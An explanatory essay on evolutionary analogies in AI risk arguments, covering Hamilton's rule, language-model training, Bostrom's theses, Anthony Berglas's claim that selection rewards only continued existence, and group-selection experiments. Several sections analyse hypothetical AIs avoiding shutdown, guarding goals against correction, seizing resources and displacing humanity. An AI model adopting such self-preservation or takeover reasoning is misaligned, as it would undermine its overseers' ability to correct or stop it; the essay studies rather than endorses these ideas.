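# Evolutionary analogies in AI risk arguments: does natural selection give any reason to expect AI to value what humans want?

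## The question and the ideas it rests on

Evolutionary analogies in AI risk arguments use natural selection to predict what AI systems will come to want or do. The comparison is attractive because, until people began building AI, natural selection was the only process known to have produced intelligent minds. Natural selection does not aim at human welfare or anything else. AI companies do have aims, but they train systems by reducing a measure of error or increasing a measure of reward, and neither measure is human welfare. This raises the question of why the products of either process would serve human welfare.

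One reply is that neither natural selection nor AI training gives a reason to expect AIs to value what humans want, and a stronger one is that something in these processes gives a reason to expect that they won't. Writers easily confuse the two replies, and telling them apart takes some biology, machine learning and a little probability.

### How a variant spreads

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). "Natural selection" means only that, when all three conditions hold, heritable variants that leave more copies become more common.

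Lewontin's list omits much of what people associate with evolution. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture as well as through genes. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. He also did not restrict the argument to organisms, so anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits may evolve.

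His simplest example is a molecule. Spiegelman and colleagues mixed RNA with raw materials and an enzyme that copies it, and found mutant RNA that resisted a copying inhibitor. With the inhibitor present, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. Suppose one mutant molecule starts among 1,000 ordinary ones and the raw materials never run out:

| Minutes | Ordinary RNA | Mutant RNA | Mutant share |
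|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 29,400 | 1,024 | 3.4% |
| 40 | 865,000 | 1.05 million | 55% |
| 60 | 25.4 million | 1.07 billion | 98% |

The ordinary RNA increases the whole time but still ends up as a negligible fraction of the total. Without the inhibitor, both kinds double every minute, and the mutant stays at one molecule in 1,001 indefinitely. "Better" here means only copying faster in that particular mixture.

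The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, drawing on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, notes that a population can meet Lewontin's conditions and still not change, because selection sometimes holds several variants in a stable balance. The conditions are enough for selection, but they don't guarantee that one variant takes over.

### Fitness, and help for relatives

Fitness is the expected rate at which a variant leaves copies in a given environment. If it were the actual number of offspring an organism left, "the fittest leave most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. Most philosophers of biology therefore treat fitness as a probabilistic disposition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*. A fit animal may leave no young through bad luck, just as a fragile glass may never break.

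Even the average number of offspring can mislead. In an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, one organism has two offspring every year, while another has one in odd years and three in even years. The averages match. After ten generations the steady line has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants and the fluctuating line has 3⁵ = 243. (The encyclopedia prints 512 for the steady line, which is one doubling short.)

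None of this yet explains why any animal would help another at its own expense. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, supplied the explanation that biologists still use. A gene can spread by helping other bodies that carry copies of it. Hamilton defined an organism's inclusive fitness by taking its own reproduction, removing the effects of help or harm from neighbours, and adding its effects on those neighbours' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. The weight is one-half for a full sibling, one-eighth for a cousin and zero for a stranger. Hamilton's rule follows: help to kin spreads when

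*rb > c*

where *r* is the relatedness of helper and recipient, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the helper, both in units of fitness.

Red squirrels in the Yukon live alone and meet other adults mostly to chase them off, so a mother who adopts an orphan gains no helper. In *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010) found five adoptions in 2,230 litters over 19 years, all by relatives. One mother already had four pups when she took in an orphan whose relatedness to her was 0.368. The published results imply that this lowered each of her own pups' chance of surviving to spring by about 3.5 percentage points. Weighted by her relatedness of one-half to each pup, the total loss was about 0.070 (4 × 0.035 × 0.5). The orphan's chance of survival in its new nest was about 0.212, so the gain, weighted by relatedness,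 was about 0.078 (0.368 × 0.212), slightly more than the loss.

Two other mothers each had three pups and an orphaned relative nearby, with relatedness of about 0.125. The same calculation gives 0.031 against 0.053, and neither mother adopted.

Five adoptions are a small sample. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* also disputes whether field studies of this type test the rule at all, since the answer can depend on how one defines costs and benefits. A simulation avoids much of this problem because the experimenters set the costs and benefits themselves. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) bred simulated robots for 500 generations. Each robot had a tiny neural network whose 33 connection strengths served as its genes, and one of the network's outputs determined whether the robot kept the reward for a food item or shared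 it with its group. The first robots, which had random genes, shared about half of their food items. By the end, robots shared nearly all items where relatedness exceeded *c/b* and almost none where it was below *c/b*.

Biologists call the robots that kept their food "selfish". A selfish trait favours its bearer's own persistence or spread at others' expense, whether or not any motive is involved, and these robots had none. Hamilton (1964) was similarly careful in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, writing that the individual "will seem to value" its neighbours' fitness according to how closely related they are, though animals do not calculate relatedness.

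Natural selection can produce real sacrifice, so equating evolution with ruthlessness leaves out a large part of the theory. But Hamilton's rule explains sacrifice between organisms that share genes. Humans and AI systems share none, so kindness between them would need another source.

### The making of a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation that typically contains billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At the start of training the numbers are random, so the output is gibberish.

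Developers then run human-written text through the network. Suppose the passage is "the cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat". If the network gave "mat" a probability of 0.10, its error, measured as the negative logarithm of that probability, is 2.30. Had it given 0.20, the error would be 1.61. Calculus shows, for every number in the network, which direction of change would lower the error, and the training program moves them all a small step that way:

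*θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old))*

Here *θ* stands for all the network's numbers, *L* for the error, *∇L* for the slope of the error with respect to each number, and *η* for the size of the step. This method is called gradient descent. Developers repeat the step over a huge amount of text, and the network gets good at prediction. Because people write about so many subjects, predicting text well requires broad knowledge, including knowledge of what people care about.

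Predicting text is still a long way from answering questions. An explainer from the University of New Mexico gives the example of someone who types that they feel overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. A model at this stage treats the message as a piece of text to continue. Developers turn it into an assistant with further training, which UT Austin's *How models are made* divides into several steps:

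- People write ideal answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
- People rank several of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings.
- The main model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
- Where a program can check the result, as when code must pass a set of tests, the program's verdict serves as the reward.

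Models that write out long chains of reasoning get a lot of training on tasks whose answers can be checked, though the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that their developers still use human feedback heavily.

This complicates the opening question, because human preferences enter training in a way that they never entered the evolution of squirrels. People wrote the text and the example answers, and people ranked the outputs. Their preferences also have a large effect. In a 2022 comparison that UT Austin cites, human raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on such feedback, to one with 175 billion that had learned only to predict text. But no step in training measures human welfare. The reward model is only a stand-in for human preference, training reinforces whatever it scores highly, and what a rater likes for a minute may not be good for anyone.

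### Two theses that do without evolution

Evolutionary arguments about AI often appear alongside two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but some of these claims could be right and others wrong. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines the orthogonality thesis as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same subgoals. A machine that counts sand and a machine that calculates digits of pi both need to keep running to pursue their goals, so each has a reason to avoid being switched off.

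Neither thesis depends on evolution, because both concern what goals are possible and what follows from having one, wherever it came from. Bostrom used evolution to contrast artificial minds with intelligent aliens. An alien that had evolved would probably have motives related to food, injury or offspring. If its species was social, it might also resent free-riders as humans do, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these things.

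Self-preservation can be explained in two different ways. Rabbits avoid foxes because rabbits that didn't left fewer descendants, and a rabbit doesn't need a reason to do it. Bostrom's sand-counter avoids shutdown because it works out that it can't count sand while switched off. A machine could behave this way even if nothing had ever reproduced.

People also sometimes draw stronger conclusions from the orthogonality thesis than it supports. It is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and doesn't cover how often each will occur. Bostrom himself thought that people could sometimes predict a machine's goals, for instance from its designers' intentions, if the designers were competent enough to build those goals in.

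### Three claims

The evolutionary arguments come down to three claims:

1. Natural selection has no tendency towards what humans value. Anthony Berglas starts from here when he argues that selection rewards only continued existence.
2. Training resembles evolution, so trained systems will depart from their training objective as evolved creatures departed from theirs.
3. AI systems will literally undergo natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition between companies to bring this about and to favour selfish systems.

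The two claims need different evidence. The claim about training rests on an analogy between evolution and gradient descent. Both are optimisation processes, meaning that they search among possibilities and keep what scores higher on some measure, but evolution works on a population of reproducing organisms, while gradient descent adjusts a single network in place. A big enough difference between them could invalidate the comparison. The claim about literal selection doesn't depend on an analogy. If AI systems vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, they meet Lewontin's conditions, even if gradient descent is nothing like evolution.

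What spreads would then depend on the environment, as it did with the RNA. Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, published in The Press in 1863, suggested that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants.

### Indifference and the odds

Suppose someone plans a picnic in a place where it rains on 10 days in 100. Their plan has no effect on the weather. That fact is enough to answer anyone who expects the sky to clear because of the picnic, but it gives no reason to expect rain. It is equally true on all 100 days, so it leaves the chance of rain at 10%. In a place where it rains on 90 days in 100, the plan still has no effect on the weather, and the chance of rain is 90%.

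Dark morning clouds, by contrast, are a reason to expect rain because they appear on a larger share of rainy days than of dry days. Suppose they appear on 9 of the 10 rainy days and 6 of the 90 dry ones. Rain then follows on 9 of the 15 mornings with dark clouds, so somebody who sees them should raise their estimate of the chance of rain from 10% to 60%.

If natural selection has no tendency towards human values, it is indifferent to them. Anyone who was counting on evolution to produce kindness should then go back to whatever odds they would have given without it. Expecting a bad outcome takes a further argument. One can argue that the odds were poor to begin with, because few of the goals an AI might plausibly end up with would suit humans. The orthogonality thesis can't establish that, since it isn't about how common such goals are. Or one can look for some feature of how AI systems come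 about that goes with bad outcomes more often than with good ones. Two candidates are departure from the training objective and selection for selfishness.

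## Berglas's argument that selection rewards only continued existence

Anthony Berglas tried to derive a forecast about AI directly from natural selection in three works. *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* dates from 2008, and the draft on his website from January 2012. In 2014 he posted *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* on the discussion site LessWrong, with long extracts from his then unfinished book, *When Computers Can Think*, which came out in February 2015.

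Berglas thought that a computer about as good at programming as people are could improve a copy of itself, that the copy could do the same, and that machines would soon be far more intelligent than their makers. He expected this to end in the destruction of humanity. He proposed outlawing faster chips and, ideally, destroying many existing ones. He thought a 10-megahertz processor with one megabyte of memory, roughly a desktop computer of 1990, could run almost everything useful except games with good graphics.

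A much-copied summary of Berglas's essay credits him with two claims. The first is that an AI has no direct evolutionary motive to be friendly to humans. Berglas did write that, in nearly those words: there is "simply nothing in it for the AI". The second is that evolution has no inherent tendency to produce what humans value, and that there is little reason to expect an arbitrary optimisation process to do so either. The summary cites other writers for this claim, including Bostrom, and Berglas's essay doesn't discuss arbitrary optimisation processes. His own view was slightly different. He thought evolution had produced everything humans value, including love and honesty, because those things helped our ancestors to breed, but he doubted that it would produce them again in software.

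### Where human kindness came from

All of a person's ancestors managed to have children, so people have inherited whatever helped with that. Berglas ran through the obvious cases. The sex drive produces children, and love for them makes parents hand over food and effort. People survive better in tribes, and tribes do better when their members help one another. Members who don't help become disliked, get less help themselves and leave fewer descendants. He ranked the objects of human goodwill as children, siblings and tribe, "in that (genetic) order", which is close to what Hamilton's rule predicts. (A full sibling is as closely related as a child, but a small child usually gains more from the help.)

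The later extracts also cover moral feeling. Most people who see an old woman leave an office with her pension in her purse don't think of killing her for it, and they wouldn't do it even if they were certain to escape punishment. Berglas's explanation was that people who break rules whenever it seems to benefit them generally get caught in the end, so people do better if they have a strong sense that the rules are real. They don't need to know what the feeling is for.

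Berglas also called moral values an illusion. A commenter objected that the origin of an instinct doesn't settle whether what it recommends is right, and Berglas answered that he was only describing where values come from. His forecast about AI doesn't depend on whether moral values are an illusion, because if human kindness has particular causes, an AI built without those causes may lack it.

### What software lacks

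An AI could move between computers or run on several at once. It would not age, it could swap its components, and it would probably keep rewriting itself. Berglas's favourite example was HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A realistic HAL would radio its memories back to Earth, so it would lose only a few hours of experience if the spaceship were destroyed.

He then argued that these causes don't apply to an AI. Software that never grows old doesn't need children to replace it, so it has no use for parental love. It can add components without a mate. It doesn't need a tribe either, because an AI that acquires more hardware can run more of itself there instead of managing colleagues. Berglas imagined three AIs, Alice, Bob and Carol, that exchange components until they are almost the same program. Alice then keeps a new component to herself to dominate the others, but Bob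 and Carol win the resulting fight, take her hardware and absorb the component. In such a world, it may not make sense to count individuals.

This explains reasonably well why AIs wouldn't evolve human family feeling. It explains less well why they would have no kindness at all, since it covers only the causes that acted on our ancestors. Developers now train language models on human writing and human ratings, and a model could learn considerate behaviour from those even though it has never had children.

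Berglas also did not take the kinship argument far enough. Two exact copies of a program have a relatedness of one, at least as long as their rivals are different programs, so Hamilton's rule, *rb > c*, becomes *b > c*. Selection would favour a copy that gave up its hardware whenever another copy gained more than it lost. Between human siblings, the gain has to be more than twice the loss. If selection acts on software at all, it could therefore produce more solidarity than any human family has. That solidarity would not extend to humans, whose relatedness to the software is zero. A perfectly united lineage might also be harder for outsiders to deal with than a divided one.

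Reciprocity is more promising because it doesn't require relatives, and Berglas allowed for it. He expected AIs to plan for the long term and build a reputation for keeping their word, which would probably matter to them as much as it does in human societies. They would do this by calculation, knowing that their partners were calculating too.

Whether this would protect humans depends on what humans can offer. Suppose that an AI and some humans exchange help repeatedly. Human help is worth *b* to the AI, and returning it costs the AI *c*. After each exchange there is a chance *w* of another, and the humans stop helping for good if the AI fails to repay them. An AI that always repays can expect *(b − c)/(1 − w)* in total. One that takes the help and gives nothing back gets *b*, once. Repaying is better when

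*wb > c*

This is Hamilton's rule with the chance of another exchange in place of relatedness. If human help is worth five times what the AI gives up in return, cooperation benefits the AI whenever that chance is above 20%. If the help is worth only 1.05 times what the AI gives up, the chance has to be above about 95%. If it is worth less than what the AI gives up, cooperation never benefits the AI, however long the relationship might last. Berglas wrote about AIs' reputation with "other powerful AGIs" (artificial general intelligences). The word "powerful" matters because reciprocity would give an AI a reason to treat people well only until it could get whatever they supply somewhere else while giving up less.

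### From no altruism to extinction

On altruism itself, the book extracts are cautious. Berglas found it hard to see what would motivate it, and saw no reason to assume that an AI would share human morality in the long run. Someone could agree with all of that and still expect AIs to ignore people, as people mostly ignore lichen. The essay predicts extinction, so it needs something more, and Berglas supplied several further premises:

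- Humans use resources that an AI could use, and they might endanger it by wrecking the planet. He asked why it would spend even 1% of the world's resources on them.
- Control over one's surroundings helps with almost any goal.
- People are competitive, so politicians, companies and armies will give their AIs competitive goals.
- No other human-like species has survived alongside ours.

The first two premises are instrumental convergence, and they would apply equally to an AI that natural selection had not shaped. Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) addresses the same step, since the natural objection is that an indifferent AI may have no particular reason to go out of its way to kill anyone. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes that even Bostrom, who wrote that humans are certainly physical resources and may be threats, never carefully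 argued that catastrophe is the default. The premise about resources looks strong for an AI that cares nothing for humans and has a use for everything it can reach, because leaving humans even a tiny share would be a loss with no benefit to the AI. It looks much weaker if the AI cares slightly about humans, or if its goal needs only a modest amount of material.

The competitive goals come from the people who give the orders. Only the extinct hominids are evidence about evolution, and they are weak evidence. Neanderthals and modern humans needed the same food and land. They also interbred, as Berglas himself mentions in the book, so most people alive today carry some Neanderthal genes.

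In every version, Berglas repeated the line that an intelligence good at world domination would be good at world domination. The joke rests on an argument about numbers. If there are many AIs and even one of them both wants to take over and can, it will. Suppose each AI independently has a 1% chance of being like that. Among a hundred AIs, the chance that there is at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But nothing in evolutionary theory gives the 1%, and the argument works equally well for an AI that wants to protect humanity and can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had proposed roughly that. He suggested building a friendly AI first, because its head start might let it stop unfriendly ones from developing. Berglas described the proposal fairly but dismissed it as probably wishful thinking, because he thought the force of evolution was too strong. He didn't explain in the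 essay how evolution would affect an AI that was already friendly and ahead, but he took that up in the 2014 post.

### The pencil and the paperclips

Suppose several superintelligent AIs all make paperclips, the stock example of a pointless goal, and a random error makes one of them lose that goal. It no longer uses resources on paperclips, so it gets better at surviving than the others and eventually displaces them. Berglas compared an assigned goal to a pencil balanced on its point. A skilful person can keep it up for quite a while, but sooner or later a puff of wind tips it over, and it never stands up again by itself.

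In Berglas's account, the AIs made paperclips because their owners would otherwise have switched them off, just as apple trees produce juicy apples because people then plant and tend them. Once humans lose control, making paperclips no longer helps the AIs survive. Berglas concluded that the only "super goal" is to exist, and that every other goal either serves it or is a mistake that selection will probably correct.

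An illustration with invented numbers gives an idea of the strength of this argument. Let the paperclip-making lineage grow by 9.5% per period and the variant without paperclips by 10%, and let the variant start at one millionth of the incumbent's size. Each period multiplies its relative size by 1.10/1.095, or about 1.0046, so it draws level after

*n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.10/1.095) ≈ 3,030 periods*

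Halfway to the point where the two are equal, the variant is still only a thousandth of the incumbent's size. By period 4,000 it is 82 times larger. So if nothing interferes, the incumbent can lose a million-to-one lead because its growth rate is half a percentage point lower.

However, 3,030 periods is a long time for nothing to interfere. It is about eight years if a period is a day, and three millennia if it is a year. A commenter on the post made the general point that selection takes time, so an AI that has crossed the universe to meet us has presumably been through some selection, but one that we have just built has been through none. The growth rates can't last either. By period 2,030 the incumbent would have multiplied by about 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the variant would still be only 1% of its size. Real AIs would run out of hardware far earlier.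 After that, the variant could grow only by taking machines from the incumbent, which might well notice.

Still, human welfare can take the place of paperclips in this example. A lineage that gives up half a percentage point of its growth to look after people has the same handicap and loses to a variant that doesn't. This gives a reason to expect kindness to disappear even if developers succeeded in building it in and no AI was hostile, which goes further than the claim that AIs have no motive for kindness. The reason holds only if many lineages copy themselves outside human control and compete for the same hardware. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, who doubt that selection by people and companies would make AI selfish, accept in *The Selfish Machine* that AIs which reproduced without supervision could be a grave danger.

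The argument also requires that looking after people put an AI at a net disadvantage. Berglas pointed out that farmers keep fat pigs and owners keep fast horses, and that AI applications attract funding partly by being useful. In that environment, a helpful variant grows faster than an unhelpful one. Another commenter told Berglas that we can know an AI will promote its own survival without knowing whether it will do so by befriending humans or by eliminating them.

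### Guarding the goal

The most common reply to Berglas was that a paperclip-maker would foresee this. Because its goal is for there to be paperclips in the future, it has a reason to stop its successors from dropping that goal and to destroy competitors while they are small. It could, for example, keep copies of its source code on several drives and check them against one another. Berglas knew the theory behind this reply, since his book lists preserving one's goals among the instrumental subgoals that Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had proposed.

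In the illustration, even light policing is enough to stop the variant from catching up. If the incumbent finds and removes 1% of the variant each period, the variant's net growth is 1.10 × 0.99 = 1.089, or 8.9%. That is below the incumbent's 9.5%, so the variant never catches up, and its relative size halves about every 126 periods. Removing 0.46% per period would also be enough. But if policing reduces the incumbent's own growth by more than 0.6 percentage points, the variant starts to gain on it again.

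Another commenter noticed that a patient paperclip-maker can avoid the handicap by putting off making paperclips, growing as fast as any rival, and starting production once it has won. Whether it would do this depends on how strongly it prefers a paperclip today to a paperclip later. A patient paperclip-maker might even beat an impatient power-seeker.

| Assumption | Incumbent's growth | Variant's growth | Outcome |
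|---|---|---|---|
| No policing | 9.5% | 10% | Variant draws level after about 3,030 periods |
| Policing removes 1% of the variant each period, at no cost | 9.5% | 8.9% | Variant never draws level |
| The same policing costs the incumbent 0.7 points of growth | 8.8% | 8.9% | Variant draws level after about 15,000 periods |
| Incumbent postpones paperclips | 10% | 10% | Variant stays at one millionth |

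One commenter accepted that an AI that doesn't guard its values will drift, but argued that the drift will stop once it happens on values that include guarding against drift. Berglas answered that it would stop only when the AI came to value its own existence, because selection would hold it there. But he gave no reason why it couldn't stop elsewhere. If an AI can protect its goal well while using few resources, that goal can last, whatever it is, so the drift could stop at other values too.

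It is unclear how well an AI could protect its goals. Before improving itself, it has to predict whether a version more capable than itself will keep the same goal. Copies that run far apart might diverge and end up fighting each other. Policing also selects for variants that escape detection, and in the illustration an undetectable variant grows at 10% again. Cancer poses a similar problem for human bodies, which suppress most of the cells that stop cooperating and start multiplying. This generally works for decades, but not forever.

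Remmelt Ellen, in *The convergent dynamic we missed* (2023), argues that the policing is bound to fail because an AI's components would have effects beyond what its built-in methods of detection and correction could control. Those effects would gradually shift the environment towards what the components need and away from what humans need. In the second row of the table, the incumbent misses 99% of the variant every period and still wins, which suggests that gaps in detection aren't enough to cause this shift. Ellen's argument also requires the part that escapes control to grow faster than correction can reduce it.

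Berglas conceded a large exception to his argument, since natural selection would no longer apply to a single AI with no competition. But he didn't expect that state to last. In the comments, he argued that the AI would have to run on many computers, that its processes would work somewhat independently, and that its components would compete. If one part developed a better theorem prover, the rest would adopt it and the old one would die out. Over time, the AI would consist of the components that were best at promoting themselves.

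The theorem prover is a poor example for Berglas's argument. The AI adopts the new prover because it proves theorems better, and an AI whose goal is to make paperclips will keep the components that help it do so. The AI is in the same position as the farmer with the pigs. To overturn the AI's goal, a component would have to spread without being useful to the AI. Berglas's book has a better analogy in plasmids, which pass DNA between bacteria and, as he described them, spread in a way that harms their hosts. Computer worms show that software can spread like that too, but Berglas didn't argue that such components would win against an AI that was trying to remove them.

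### Whether selection defeats orthogonality

The title of Berglas's 2014 post overstates his argument. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Berglas's own scenario starts with superintelligent AIs that make paperclips. He denies only that such a combination would last. When a commenter pressed him, he agreed that the thesis was "obviously sound for an instant" and that the open question was whether goals are stable. Stability still matters because, as the same commenter remarked, an AI that wants paperclips for a nanosecond is no threat, and many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a machine keeps some arbitrary goal while it becomes vastly more capable.

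Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "goal". Berglas applied it to the genes of apple trees and worms, and treated toasters and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in the same way. People throw away toasters that don't toast, and IBM's engineers would have given up on a Deep Blue that played badly, so in that sense the survival of both depended on doing their jobs. But Deep Blue had no plans for its own survival, and nobody had to worry that it would resist being switched off. A critic in the comments accused Berglas of treating an eventual outcome of selection as a present motive, and the criticism seems right. At most, his premises imply that after enough selection the surviving AIs will behave in ways that help them, or their lineage, to persist.

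Even AI systems shaped by selection needn't want to persist. The program that lists the files in a folder runs for a fraction of a second and stops, yet an enormous number of computers have a copy. The giant Pacific octopus, one of Berglas's examples, dies soon after producing offspring. Selection favors variants that leave copies, and a strong attachment to one's own continued existence is only one way to do that.

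In the 2008 essay, Berglas treated survival as a subgoal of almost any other goal, as Bostrom does. By 2014 he denied that existence was a subgoal of anything, though he could have kept the earlier view alongside his argument from selection. The earlier view applies even to a single new AI with no rivals, as long as it can reason about its future. The argument from selection requires a population of AIs and plenty of time, but it also covers AIs that don't reason about survival.

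Berglas admitted that part of his case was a tautology: the AIs whose goals are best for existence will be the ones that exist. He also admitted that it was unclear what those goals would be, and suggested that being friendly to other AIs might be one. *There is only one goal or drive*, another writer's version of the thesis, has a similar problem because it equates long-run competence with self-perpetuation. Biologists avoid this circularity by specifying which traits do well in which environment. Doing the same for AI would require specifying what gets a program copied, which can't be derived from Berglas's general principle.

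### Selection for intelligence itself

A pseudonymous writer called lumpenspace did propose an answer in April 2026. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip-maker is a possible mind. The disagreement is about what real training, self-modification and competition tend to produce. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, lumpenspace argues that agents whose goals lead naturally to more intelligence have a Darwinian advantage, and that if there is an ultimate attractor, it is intelligence.

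This reasoning resembles the paperclip mutation, but Berglas's AI loses because it spends resources on paperclips, while lumpenspace argues that just continuing to want them is a handicap. "Paperclip" is a human-sized concept, and an AI whose understanding of physics keeps changing has to keep translating it into new terms. The AI must also keep treating the goal as final after working out that the goal was an accident of training, and reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. A rival that values capability for its own sake has none of these burdens.

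Berglas had also expected AIs to become ever more intelligent, because less intelligent ones would lose their hardware, but he saw intelligence as a means of staying in existence. The distinction matters wherever a simple program can make more copies of itself than a clever one. A commenter on the 2026 post pointed out that ants are enormously successful without being very bright, and suggested that a world where copying is easy might favour huge numbers of small, fast-changing agents. In reply, lumpenspace said that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That may be true of ants, but it doesn't show that an intelligent agent would always see the danger in time. Lewontin's conditions also don't favour intelligence over any other way of leaving copies, so Berglas's vaguer thesis is safer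 on this point.

A single dominant AI is a problem for both writers' arguments. The 2026 post calls this the crux, since a system with a stupid goal might need to win only once and could then suppress all competition. It argues that staying in charge is very demanding. The AI would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants, so it could never stop being intelligent. But a paperclip-maker could do all of this for the sake of paperclips, needing intelligence without valuing it above everything else.

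The remaining question is how many resources translation uses, and lumpenspace gives no estimate. An AI with a planet's worth of computers might need only a trivial share of them to keep track of what counts as a paperclip. If this lowered its growth from 10% to 9.999% per period, a variant growing at the full 10% from one millionth of the incumbent's size would need about 1.5 million periods to catch up, and very slight policing would stop it.

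Unlike Berglas, lumpenspace lists observations that would count against the thesis. One is capable models keeping their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, and another is agents built to pursue intelligence routinely losing to agents with narrow goals in complex environments. Neither writer is very reassuring about what will happen to humans. In the comments, lumpenspace says the post doesn't argue that peaceful coexistence is likely.

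## Beetles, hens and digital organisms bred to a human criterion

Berglas and his critics reasoned about selection from first principles. Biologists and programmers have also run many selection experiments in which a person chose the criterion, the rule that decides which individuals or groups reproduce. If selection had a built-in tendency to produce what people hope for, it should show up in these experiments, because the people who set them up were hoping for a particular result.

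### The hope for restrained breeding

Foxes that breed as fast as they can may eat all the rabbits and starve. Before the mid-1960s, biologists often explained animal behaviour by the good of the group. *Ronald Fisher and group selection* gives the example of a species lowering its reproduction ahead of a shortage, an idea prominently supported by Vero Wynne-Edwards. In *Levels of Selection*, Sinervo (1997) explains the reasoning that groups that strip their food supply die out, while groups whose members limit their own breeding last longer, so restraint spreads. Biologists call this group selection because it works through the survival and spread of whole groups.

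George Williams and other critics replied that animals that hold back share the benefits with neighbours that don't. Suppose 20 foxes live in a valley. One of them raises one cub fewer than it could, and the rabbits this saves feed four extra cubs, spread evenly over all 20 foxes. The valley gains three cubs, but the restrained fox is 0.8 of a cub worse off and every other fox is 0.2 better off, so any gene that made it hold back becomes rarer. Groups also die out much more slowly than foxes breed, so selection between groups has little chance to reverse the loss.

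Yudkowsky's *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) applies Hamilton's rule to restraint, with *r* as the average relatedness between an animal that shows restraint and all the neighbours who benefit. Yudkowsky cites a simulation in which altruism reduces fitness by 3%, purely altruistic groups do twice as well as purely selfish ones, and each group has 25 members. Altruists and selfish individuals both persist under these conditions, but the altruists disappear if the group size doubles to 50 or the reduction in fitness doubles to 6%.

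The idea did no better in the field, where predator and prey populations crash all the time. Even *Multilevel selection* (Goodnight, 2005), which defends group selection in general, lists Wynne-Edwards's account of self-regulating populations among the "dismal failures".

### Flour beetles selected by the group

In 1976 the biologist Michael Wade published an experiment that artificially imposed strong selection between groups, which is rare in nature. He used *Tribolium castaneum*, a small beetle that lives and breeds in flour. Each treatment had 48 groups, each founded by 16 adults. Every 37 days Wade counted the adults. In one treatment he used the largest groups to found the next round, and in another he used the smallest. In a control treatment every group founded one successor whatever its size, so the only selection was among the beetles within each group.

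Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) give the final averages for the two selected treatments in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. The control figure comes from Wade.

| Groups that founded the next round | Adults per group after nine rounds |
|---|---|
| The largest | 178 |
| Every group | About 50 |
| The smallest | 20 |

The control groups had averaged over 200 adults at first, so selecting the largest groups mostly prevented a decline. Wade attributed the decline to selection within groups.

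Cannibalism explains part of it. A beetle that eats another beetle's young has an advantage within its group, but a group full of cannibals ends up small. Goldsby and colleagues report that cannibalism was lower in the lines Wade selected for large groups and higher in those he selected for small ones.

A group of beetles can stay small because its members lay few eggs or because they eat each other's. Wade couldn't tell which from his count of adults, so picking the smallest groups favoured both traits. Selection within each group favoured only cannibalism, because a beetle that eats its neighbours' eggs leaves relatively more descendants, while one that lays fewer eggs than its neighbours leaves fewer.

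Yudkowsky used the small-group half of the experiment to explain what had gone wrong with Wynne-Edwards's idea. He argued that its supporters had started from an outcome they found beautiful, foxes and rabbits in harmony, and then looked for a reason why nature would produce it. Someone who asked neutrally what selection for small groups would favour should have thought of eating other individuals' young long before voluntary restraint. Natural selection had not produced the answer that human taste suggested, and he saw "no principled reason for their outputs to correlate".

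That seems right as a warning about wishful prediction, and it supports the claim that selection doesn't favor outcomes because people want them. But the essay leaves out the other half of the experiment, in which beetles of the same species, selected by the same procedure, ended up less cannibalistic than the lines bred for small groups. Wade also attributed the differences in group size partly to changes in egg-laying, development time and body weight, so the beetles in the small groups may have bred less as well as being more cannibalistic, though laying fewer eggs could be a sign of poor health rather than the restraint people had hoped for. Wade selected groups for being small, whereas Wynne-Edwards imagined groups that survived because they didn't run out of food. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether restraint can evolve at all.

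Selection between groups can preserve a variety of behaviors that competition within groups would otherwise reduce, at least in software. Goldsby and colleagues worked with digital organisms, which are short computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. They divided the organisms into 400 groups. Each organism could run faster by performing one of five tasks, and the most rewarded task quadrupled its speed, so organisms that did it tended to crowd out the rest. At regular intervals, the researchers drew groups at random, five at a time, and copied whichever group performed the widest variety of tasks. The average group performed 4.51 kinds of task with this selection between groups and 0.77 without it.

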